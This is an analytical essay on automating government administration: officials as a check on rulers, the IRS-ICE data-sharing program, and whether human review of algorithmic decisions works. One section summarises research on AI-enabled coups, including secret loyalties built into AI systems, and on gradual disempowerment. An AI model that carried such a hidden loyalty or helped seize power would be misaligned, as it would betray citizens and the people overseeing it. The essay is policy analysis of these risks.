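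Automation encourages rigid rules, however, because "any deposit" is easier to program than "money she can live on". Software also applies a bad rule more completely than people do. Some clerks would have asked about the R700 and quietly ignored it. That would have treated people unequally, and perhaps breached the clerks' instructions, but it would have kept some people fed while the rule was in force.

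Other losses would remain even with a good rule and an excellent language model. Nobody would answer for the individual decision, and the software that made it could never be in the claimant's position. The agency would also have reason to restrict exceptions, because its software would repeat every mistaken one. The lack of an accountable person probably matters most to a benefits claimant. It is also the easiest loss to repair, because the agency could give a named official the duty and the power to correct her case.

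Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron suggest in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the basis of the agencies' legitimacy. A program that gathers claimants' explanations for an officer who can act on them might meet that standard, but the one that closes claims at midnight would not.

So the fourth premise is false of an office where officers phone people and can excuse them. It is much closer to true of the Dutch childcare office before 2019, where parents would have lost very little if the officials who calculated the debts had been replaced. But an agency that had replaced them would have had nobody to give the discretion back to when the court reversed its position.

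## Officials as a limit on those in power

When an agency replaces officials who can make exceptions, it also loses people who could refuse to carry out its orders. This hardly matters to a claimant with late payslips, but it matters much more if a government wants to do serious wrong to a great many people, because until now it has needed other people's help to do so.

### The argument

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to watch and act for him.

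1. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, such as clerks, tax collectors, police officers and soldiers.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, leak or resign, and a ruler who expects them to do so will avoid some orders altogether.
3. Machines that do the same work remove the need for those people.
4. So rulers lose a limit on their power that was never in any constitution.

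This differs from the worry that nobody answers for a particular decision. An agency could name someone responsible for each claim and still employ only five people, all of whom do whatever the minister wants.

### Drift and seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens influence the state by voting, but also by being needed, because a state that wants taxes, skilled workers and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police. If AI systems generate the revenue, run the administration and do the fighting, a state has less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

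Officials could stop being a limit on those in power without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states are doing it, because software is cheaper than officials, and because it doesn't build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Each step can be sensible by itself, as when a benefits agency automates routine claims to save money. Elections might continue but matter less and less. Making each AI system do what its operator asks would not prevent this, because the operators' own incentives would be drifting away from what citizens need.

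Their closest real example is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on taxing its people. Political scientists disagree about how much this harms democracy. Michael Ross has found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. So dependence on citizens is probably one of several things that keep a state responsive, and strong institutions may survive even when the state depends less on its citizens.

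The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to predictions that extend to human extinction, as Kulveit's does, but the narrower argument about officials requires much less progress. The Dutch tax office decides most returns with ordinary software, and governments that hope to hand whole tasks to AI agents could automate considerably more without any new breakthrough.

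*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, such as a head of state and a few allies or the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It identifies three dangers. A leader could openly insist that the AI systems in the army and civil service be loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In each case the plotters need far fewer willing helpers than in the past.

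The two accounts differ about who ends up in charge. A coup leaves identifiable people in power, whereas after gradual disempowerment perhaps no human is really in control, including the ministers who signed the contracts. To prevent a coup, auditors can check software for secret loyalties and a government can forbid software that obeys one person, but neither measure helps much against thousands of separate, lawful decisions to save money. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

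The drift could also make a coup easier. If an agency automates for good reasons under one government, the next government inherits a system that needs few people to run it.

### Berlin in 1920

The Kapp Putsch, a failed coup, is good evidence for the first two premises. On 13 March 1920 a brigade of right-wing soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a former official, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Kapp held the ministries, but senior civil servants wouldn't take his orders and the central bank wouldn't pay out money on his signature. The unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's power and water. Kapp gave up after four days.

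It is hard to know how much of Kapp's failure was due to the officials and how much to the strike. Both deprived him of people who knew how to run things, and he couldn't govern without them even though he had armed men. If the payments and power stations had been automated, he would have needed only the passwords to control them.

### The Netherlands under occupation

The same limit can fail completely, as it did in the Netherlands under German occupation. In October 1940 the occupiers told public servants to declare whether they were Jewish, and nearly all of them filled in the form. The Germans then removed the Jewish officials from their posts, including Lodewijk Visser, the president of the Supreme Court. His fellow judges made no public protest. In 1941 municipal clerks registered the country's Jews. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of population records, had designed an identity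 card that was unusually hard to forge. The Nazis murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, or nearly three quarters, compared with about a quarter in France.

The records are only one of several reasons historians give for that difference. But the clerks' behaviour shows how weak the second premise can be. Each clerk did a small task that looked like ordinary paperwork, the penalty for refusing was frightening, and the victims were a minority. Berlin's civil servants, by contrast, acted alongside millions of strikers to defend a government that employed them.

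Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run by people have committed genocide, but they reply that those states still depended on people, so they would eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is true but not very comforting, since it took the Allied armies to end the German occupation of the Netherlands, and most Dutch Jews were dead by then. The argument is better if it claims only that officials sometimes refuse, and that a ruler has to allow for this because nobody can be sure in advance when it will happen. Rulers who use machines that always obey don't face that uncertainty.

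### Why machine-readable records matter

The Dutch resistance understood the importance of the records. In March 1943 a group disguised as policemen blew up and set fire to the Amsterdam population registry, destroying part of the card index, which was kept in one building. A similar attack would do less damage to a modern database because it has copies elsewhere.

A ruler needs people to find his targets as well as to arrest them. When only local officials knew who lived where, they could claim not to know. Legibility, in Scott's sense, reduces the ruler's dependence on these officials by putting their knowledge in a file. Machine-readability reduces it further because nobody has to open the file. If two agencies use the same identity number, a single query can compare their records on millions of people without any official having to look up a neighbour's name and wonder why it is wanted.

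Secrecy becomes easier too. Suppose that each person who knows about an improper order has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others. If 500 clerks have to search their files, the chance that none of them talks is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If five engineers can do the same job, it is 95%. (Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so they often talk together or keep quiet together, as in the Netherlands.)

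### The order on information silos

President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) on 20 March 2025. To find waste, fraud and abuse, it tells the heads of American federal agencies to give officials chosen by them or the president full and prompt access to all unclassified records. This includes sharing records between agencies and combining them. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that stood in the way. The federal government must also get "unfettered access" to data from every state programme it helps to fund, even if a private company holds them. These instructions apply only as far as the law allows.

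The government argues that separate databases hide fraud, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) presents the order entirely in those terms. The argument has some merit, since an agency that doesn't know someone has died will keep paying them. In January 2025 the Treasury reported that five months of access to the full Social Security death records had helped it prevent or recover $31 million in payments to dead people. Federal agencies estimated that they made about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, though that figure includes honest mistakes and missing paperwork.

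Congress had authorised that link for a limited time and a particular purpose, whereas the order covers nearly everything. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the order ignores good practice in data security and sacrifices privacy to help with deportations. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that the administration was linking Social Security and homeland security data into a national citizenship database, ostensibly so that election officials could check who may vote. The administration was also building a master database at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. Brangham and Hudgins, of PBS, cited a report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was getting access to Medicaid data.

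### What happened at the tax agency

The best-documented link is between the IRS and ICE. Its legal basis is an exception in the tax code for criminal investigations, not the March order. Its purpose was deportation, so the argument about fraud doesn't apply to it.

American tax records are unusually well protected because of Richard Nixon. In 1972 his lawyer John Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters, with the Treasury secretary's support, locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Congress later set strict legal conditions on when the IRS may share taxpayer information. An official who deliberately breaks them can go to prison for up to five years.

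In February 2025 ICE asked the IRS for information on about 700,000 people with final deportation orders. Douglas O'Donnell, a senior IRS official, said the law did not permit it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows* (2025), which draws on court records. ProPublica reports that the IRS's top lawyer also refused, and that the administration appointed Andrew De Mello instead because it expected him to be more willing. In April the two agencies signed an agreement that included legal safeguards. The acting commissioner of the IRS resigned over it, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*.

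In June ICE asked for the records of 7.6 million people. De Mello found that the request didn't meet the agreement's conditions and declined to process it. People familiar with the dispute told ProPublica that the administration forced him out two days later. ICE then submitted a list of 1.28 million people.

Meanwhile, engineers were building a program to answer such requests. Former officials said that until then a request had rarely covered more than a dozen people, and IRS staff could consider whether each request was lawful. The agency handles about 30,000 requests in a typical year. At that rate, 1.28 million would have taken more than 42 years. Several engineers and lawyers avoided the project because they feared prosecution, but others built the system.

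The law requires ICE to supply the taxpayer's address when it asks the IRS for information. The program meant to check this accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). If the name and tax number matched, the program released the person's last known address without comparing it with the one ICE had given. Thomson Reuters adds that the program could not detect entries such as "Failed to Provide". A clerk would have noticed them straight away. The IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses, and later estimated that the address ICE supplied had been incomplete or insufficient in fewer than 5% of those cases.

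The courts have treated the agreement and the program differently. In February 2026 a federal appeals court held that the agreement was probably lawful, because the tax code lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request. In September another panel of the same court upheld an order blocking the program. The judges objected that it checked millions of records "without any individual review", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). They also found that it didn't limit access to the data to people working directly on a criminal case. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 results.

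This case partly supports both sides of the argument. The officials' refusals had some effect, since the final list was a sixth as long as the one De Mello turned down. But the administration could replace each person who refused, and the program greatly reduced the number of people whose agreement the administration needed. This is a small-scale example of the third premise, and the software involved did little more than match two lists.

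### Software that refuses

Designers could build machines that refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to use only AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025), partly to stop officials from using AI agents as henchmen who never object. Such software could be better than people in some ways. It has no family to threaten, it applies the same rule in every office, and it can record everything it does. It can also check signatures, and Kapp couldn't get money because he lacked a valid one.

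But the IRS program did refuse requests, and its test for a valid address was almost worthless. A program's refusals have to depend on whether an order is lawful, which is often much harder to check than whether a field contains five digits. A lawyer who saw a request for 7.6 million people could doubt that there were 7.6 million criminal investigations, and a program would have to be able to flag the request for the same reason.

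Somebody outside the ruler's control must also decide what the software refuses, and be able to stop him from changing it. When the administration removed De Mello, every other official at the IRS still had a conscience and a fear of prison. But if an administration can edit one line of a shared program, it can remove the refusal everywhere at once. Software with a secret loyalty would be even harder to guard against, because it might pass every ordinary test and refuse only the wrong people.

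The proposal for complete records is more promising. The IRS could tell the court exactly how many addresses it had disclosed and how it had matched them, which would have been difficult with paper files. But the records did not stop the disclosures. A log can limit a ruler only if someone who doesn't answer to that ruler reads it in time and has the power to act on it.

### When officials defy an elected government

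Disobedience isn't always admirable. In the Kapp Putsch, most of the generals also disobeyed, refusing the elected government's order to defend Berlin. For decades, officials in southern US states used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, despite the constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War. Voters presumably want the government they choose to be able to carry out its programme. A White House spokeswoman made this point to ProPublica, saying that Americans had elected Trump on his promise of mass deportations.

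This is a strong objection to officials who obstruct lawful policies they dislike. It is much weaker against O'Donnell and De Mello, who gave legal reasons in writing that a court could later examine. Officials who do that leave the final decision to someone else instead of taking it for themselves by quietly losing the files.

For the objection to defeat the argument, machines would also have to stop obeying an elected government once it was no longer elected or broke the law. Software that simply obeys whoever controls it would serve a president who had lost an election and refused to leave just as well as one who had won. People who want officials to be more obedient therefore have as much need as their opponents for software that can refuse orders.

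### Courts and legislatures

The remaining objection is that modern states no longer rely on clerks' consciences, because courts and parliaments can stop a government that breaks the law. The September ruling is good evidence for this. When the administration complained that the order got in the way of law enforcement, the judges called that "a gripe with Congress, not the court". As FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports, they also warned that staff who wilfully disclosed more data could face criminal penalties, a threat that can deter people but not machines.

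A court can act only if someone brings it a case it is willing to hear. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, the government argued that the organisations suing it had suffered no injury and that there was no final decision for a court to review. The judges disagreed with the government about the program, though an earlier panel had accepted that the agreement was not a final decision. If the judges had accepted the same argument for the program, nobody would have ruled on whether a number in the address field was enough.

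Judges also need to know what happened. The public learned about the program because someone leaked its blueprint to journalists, and the court file contained emails in which officials explained why they had refused. An agency with hardly any staff would produce fewer leaks and fewer such emails. Its logs might replace that evidence, if the court could obtain and trust them.

A legislature can limit the executive only if its members choose to use their power. After the IRS admitted its mistakes, eight senators wrote to the agencies for details, and members of the minority party on a House committee asked for an investigation. Congress could tighten the law on tax records or loosen it. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in December, would write the president's order on information silos into statute. If Congress passed it, it would be supporting the consolidation of data,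 as the Constitution allows it to do.

Finally, court orders depend on officials to obey them. The first order against the IRS came in November 2025, after ICE had received the addresses. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts forbade ICE to look at or act on them. The government appealed, and the Congressional Research Service listed the appeal as pending in September. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone at ICE has opened the file since, so the people most likely to notice and tell the judge are those who work there.

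## Whether human review restores oversight

The usual remedy is to keep the software and have a person check its decisions. An agency whose program closes late claims at midnight could hold back the letters until an officer had checked each closure the next morning. If the officer rang the claimant and heard about the hospital, the claimant would keep her benefit and the agency would still save money on most claims. But the officer could also approve ninety closures in a morning without ringing anyone.

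### What a reviewer needs

To catch a machine's mistakes, a reviewer needs the competence, authority and time to decide the case herself. She also needs information the machine didn't have, and to be free to disagree with it without penalty.

Without that information, she can only confirm that the program compared two dates correctly, which it almost always does. South Africa's grants tribunal was in this position because it couldn't accept new evidence. To find out about the hospital stay, an officer needs a telephone and permission to use it. She also needs time. An officer who reviews ninety files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each, and one unanswered call can use up most of that.

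An agency can penalize officers for overruling software without meaning to. Suppose an officer pays a claim that the software flagged, and it turns out to be fraudulent. The file shows that she overruled a warning. If she instead approves a wrongful refusal, she has only done what the system recommended, like everyone else in the office. Similarly, if overruling the software takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, while agreeing takes one click, a tired officer will agree more often than she should. The agency could balance this by also asking officers to justify a random sample of the decisions in which they agreed with the software.

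### How well people check machines

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word. Green compared these policies with research on how people use such tools and concluded that people can't reliably provide any of the three kinds of oversight.

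Much of that research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, people still showed automation bias after they were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Explanations of the machine's advice, which several policies recommend, sometimes made people trust that advice more even when it was wrong.

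Green's conclusion rests on his reading of many studies. In some of them, people predicted what strangers would do from the same few facts that the algorithm had, so they had little to add. One of his counter-examples comes from a job where staff knew more than the software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score before they decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. The same paper cites research in which people relied too much on a machine when they were short of time, and relied on it less when they had to answer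 to others.

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better alone and worsened them when the AI was.

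Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, based on 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the two reviews share hardly any studies, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke.

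These averages undermine the assumption that adding a person to accurate software makes it more accurate. Review could still be useful to an agency that cares most about a few disastrous mistakes, because an officer might catch those and still lower the average by spoiling several good decisions. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and the result may have another explanation. An officer divides the work in this way by asking claimants why they are late while the software checks their income, rather than by repeating the software's check.

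Better software can also make people check less carefully. Suppose checking a file properly takes 20 minutes. If the software is wrong about one file in five, a reviewer finds a mistake about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, she finds one about every 33 hours, and may reasonably decide to spend her time on something else. Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Those who received advice from a better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately. He concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together may require a worse AI. It would be strange for an agency to buy worse software, though, when it could keep the good software and give officers only the doubtful cases.

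People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have helped them resist bad advice, but apparently didn't make them much more willing to take good advice. An agency that trains its reviewers to be suspicious should therefore count how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they accept incorrect advice.

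### Blind and selective acceptance

A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the machine's mistakes, and one who accepts its advice only when it fits her prejudices adds mistakes of her own. The second reviewer may look conscientious because she often overrules the software.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for both problems in three Dutch experiments. Participants judged teachers after they saw a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came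 from the algorithm or the expert.

Neither problem appeared in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The prejudice in the second experiment may also have been a chance result, or civil servants may differ from the public in some other way.

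The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who hire staff or lend money. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no advice, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

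The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed both AIs equally often. Without advice, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following the advice would have earned most of them more money.

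Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it suited their own preferences, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that those preferences influenced choices about equally with and without an AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) says in the Commission's summary that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, so a reviewer who notices discrimination may still not object.

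A more recent American experiment found something closer to blind acceptance. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two not. Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose both groups at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. This happened whichever group it recommended, which suggests they weren't just following advice that fitted their prejudices. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

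The participants weren't professional recruiters. They had four similar applicants to compare and a minute for each, so it was understandable that they used the AI's recommendation to break ties. Each choice was easy to defend, and the discrimination appeared only when researchers added up hundreds of them. A conscientious reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time could miss it too.

American judges seem to have the opposite fault. Green reports that they often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Counting overrides alone would make these judges look like good supervisors of the algorithm. It would be better to compare overrides for people from different groups with the same score, and to find out how many overrides were right.

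### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. If an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud. Like Robodebt's software, it sometimes spread a claimant's earnings evenly over weeks when she hadn't worked. The penalty was four times the benefit in dispute, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 would owe $10,000 in total, plus interest.

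MiDAS is unusual because the agency later published error rates for decisions with and without human involvement. Robert Charette, in an article on MiDAS for *IEEE Spectrum* (2018), gives its figures for the period up to September 2015:

| | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The table can't establish that people prevented about half the mistakes, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases they would handle, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose that weak accusations were wrong 90% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time. If weak accusations made up 90% of the cases that MiDAS decided alone but only 8% of those that people handled, 85% of the findings in the first group and 44% in the second would be wrong. The officers could have produced those same error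 rates by approving every accusation.

Something like this may have happened. People who never saw the questionnaire couldn't explain themselves, and the system could decide their cases on its own. People who replied could sometimes clear up a misunderstanding before anyone made a finding of fraud, which would keep their cases out of the table. The claimants' answers would then explain much of the lower error rate. The comparison could also be unfair to the officers if they received the most difficult cases. And "some human involvement" could mean anything from an investigation to a click.

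The agency could have settled the question by having officers review a random sample of cases. Even without that, the table shows that involving a person was far from enough, because nearly 10,000 of the findings with human involvement were wrong. In 2015 the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself, and Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

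### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light indicated only whether the plant had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the operators.

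The officer with ninety files could end up in the same position. If a newspaper finds a sick woman who lost her benefit, the agency can truthfully say that a trained officer approved the decision. But the officer didn't choose the threshold, the size of her queue or what appeared on her screen.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies also had more influence than the detective over whether Detroit used it.

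Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. They should have treated a match from a system that is nearly always wrong as only a starting point, and detectives have ways to check one. People in a crumple zone are sometimes at fault, depending on what they could have done with the time and information they had. A reviewer is partly to blame if she had an hour and a telephone and used neither, but most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job if it gave her only five minutes and a score. If agencies name an official to answer for each case, as proposed, they also need to give her the means to correct mistakes, or she will be blamed for ones she could do nothing about.

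### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named by analogy with greenwashing. The term refers to language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a human without saying what that person does. The paper argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is usually misleading. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller that sends commands back to the motors, and a person can be part of that circuit. Deciding on a benefit claim is different, because the agency closes the claim and may never find out whether its decision was right. The professionals in the Commission's study similarly complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out.

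Green describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Both descriptions could be sincere. But if staff usually follow the algorithm, calling it a second opinion doesn't answer the critics, and if they usually don't, it is unclear what purpose its precision serves.

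*Humanwashing* suggests asking whether the person takes part while the software is learning or while it is making decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence there is of that effect. These questions also help in reading statistics about human review. A 2024 Resume Builder survey found that only 21% of companies reject job applicants without human review, but the figure doesn't show how long reviewers spend on each application or whether they have ever overturned one of the software's rejections.

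### Four legal designs

Recent laws and proposals differ a good deal in what they ask of reviewers.

| | Who must review | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained staff of the organisation using the system | While a high-risk system is in use | To disregard or reverse its output, or stop it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person acting for the organisation that decided | After a solely automated decision, if the person affected asks | To intervene when she contests the decision |
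| California's SB 947 (2026) | A person acting for the employer | Before the employer disciplines or dismisses a worker | To check the output against other information |
| Australia's disclosure duty | Nobody | – | None |

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), override the system and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

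These rules cover competence and authority well, but they don't limit how many files an overseer handles or require anyone to look at each decision. A claimant can't use Article 14 to demand that somebody reconsider her case. For systems that decide on benefits or job applications, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

The British Act lets organisations make most kinds of automated decision, with stricter rules for those based on sensitive data such as health records. If the decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and offer safeguards like those in Article 22 of the GDPR, including human intervention. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The right to human intervention gives the claimant something that Article 14 doesn't, but, as with Article 22, her payments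 may have stopped by the time she uses it.

SB 947 covers only employment, so it would not help someone claiming a benefit or applying for a loan. But of the four, it comes closest to requiring independent information. An employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, and the reviewer has to look beyond the software's output for evidence that supports it. If a delivery company's software flagged a driver as slow, for instance, the company would have to check whether her van had broken down. The review takes place before the worker loses her job, though the reviewer still works for the employer that wants to dismiss her.

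Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make and what kinds of personal information the programs use to make them. They don't have to review the decisions or explain them to the people affected. A policy could mention that software compares tax records with benefit claims and leave out the averaging that made Robodebt so harmful. But one advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR and the British Act is that the duty also covers programs that contribute substantially and directly to a human's decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer.

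### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should have no general right to a human decision when they deal with the state. He considers several reasons for such a right: people want to take part in decisions and hear the reasons for them, and software may be inaccurate, pay too little attention to the individual, or give governments and companies more power over everyone else.

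Huq thinks a human decision-maker wouldn't reliably solve any of these problems. Officials also rely on generalisations, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. A powerful agency is no less powerful when an official makes its decisions. And if the software makes fewer mistakes, people who insist on a human may get worse decisions. He tentatively suggests that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would be easier to justify.

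The experiments support Huq on accuracy, since adding a person to a better-performing AI tended to make the results worse. But statistical calibration is measured across groups of claims. If a model is well calibrated, about 81 of every 100 claims that it scores at 0.81 will fail. A woman whose claim is among the other 19 can't fault the calibration, but she still needs somebody to find out that her claim is sound. Huq could answer that software might do this, if the agency let her send it new evidence. That is a reasonable answer where the software can recognise an unexpected reason and is allowed to act on it.

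Enforcement is a bigger problem for his alternative. Showing that a model is badly calibrated takes thousands of results, which the agency has and the claimant doesn't. She can write a short letter asking for a person to look at her case, but a right to good calibration would need a regulator or another independent body to test the software for everyone. That right would help her little if the body was underfunded or never did the testing.

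Huq argues only against a general right to a human decision, so he could still accept exceptions where role-reversibility matters, such as decisions to send someone to prison. Claimants probably need only a narrower right, to have their objections to a decision considered by a person with the power to correct it.

### Other ways to find mistakes

Review on request provides this, and it costs little because most people don't ask for it. But Green points out that it puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know that they can ask or can't manage it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses claims from 10,000 people a year. If 15% of those people ask for a review, and reviewers correct two thirds of their cases, 1,000 people get their money and 9,000 don't.

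A random audit helps fewer people directly, but the agency learns more from it. If auditors investigate 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, they should find about 100 wrong ones. The agency can then estimate that between 8% and 12% of all its refusals are wrong. If 40 of the 100 people wrongly refused had been in hospital, about 4,000 refusals probably have the same cause, and the agency can look for those claimants and change the rule. The auditors should decide each case before they see the software's decision, because Green reports that people use algorithms better when they have to make a preliminary decision of their own.

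An agency can also test its reviewers before it relies on them. Walter (2023) recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and with an explanation of the algorithm. An agency's reviewers may therefore not improve with experience.

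A simple test would use 600 old claims that the agency has since investigated fully. Suppose that officers alone get 90 wrong, the software alone gets 60, and officers with the software get 66. The officers make fewer mistakes with the software than without it, but six more than the software makes alone. The agency should then ask whether the mistakes the officers caught were more serious than the ones they added. People who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so the agency should repeat the test later by slipping known mistakes into the officers' ordinary work.

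Green wants agencies to do this kind of testing before they use an algorithm. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and publish both. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would be slow, and few people may want to read a report on benefits software. But it puts the responsibility on the people who choose the system, whereas requiring a reviewer for every decision leaves much of it with the reviewer.

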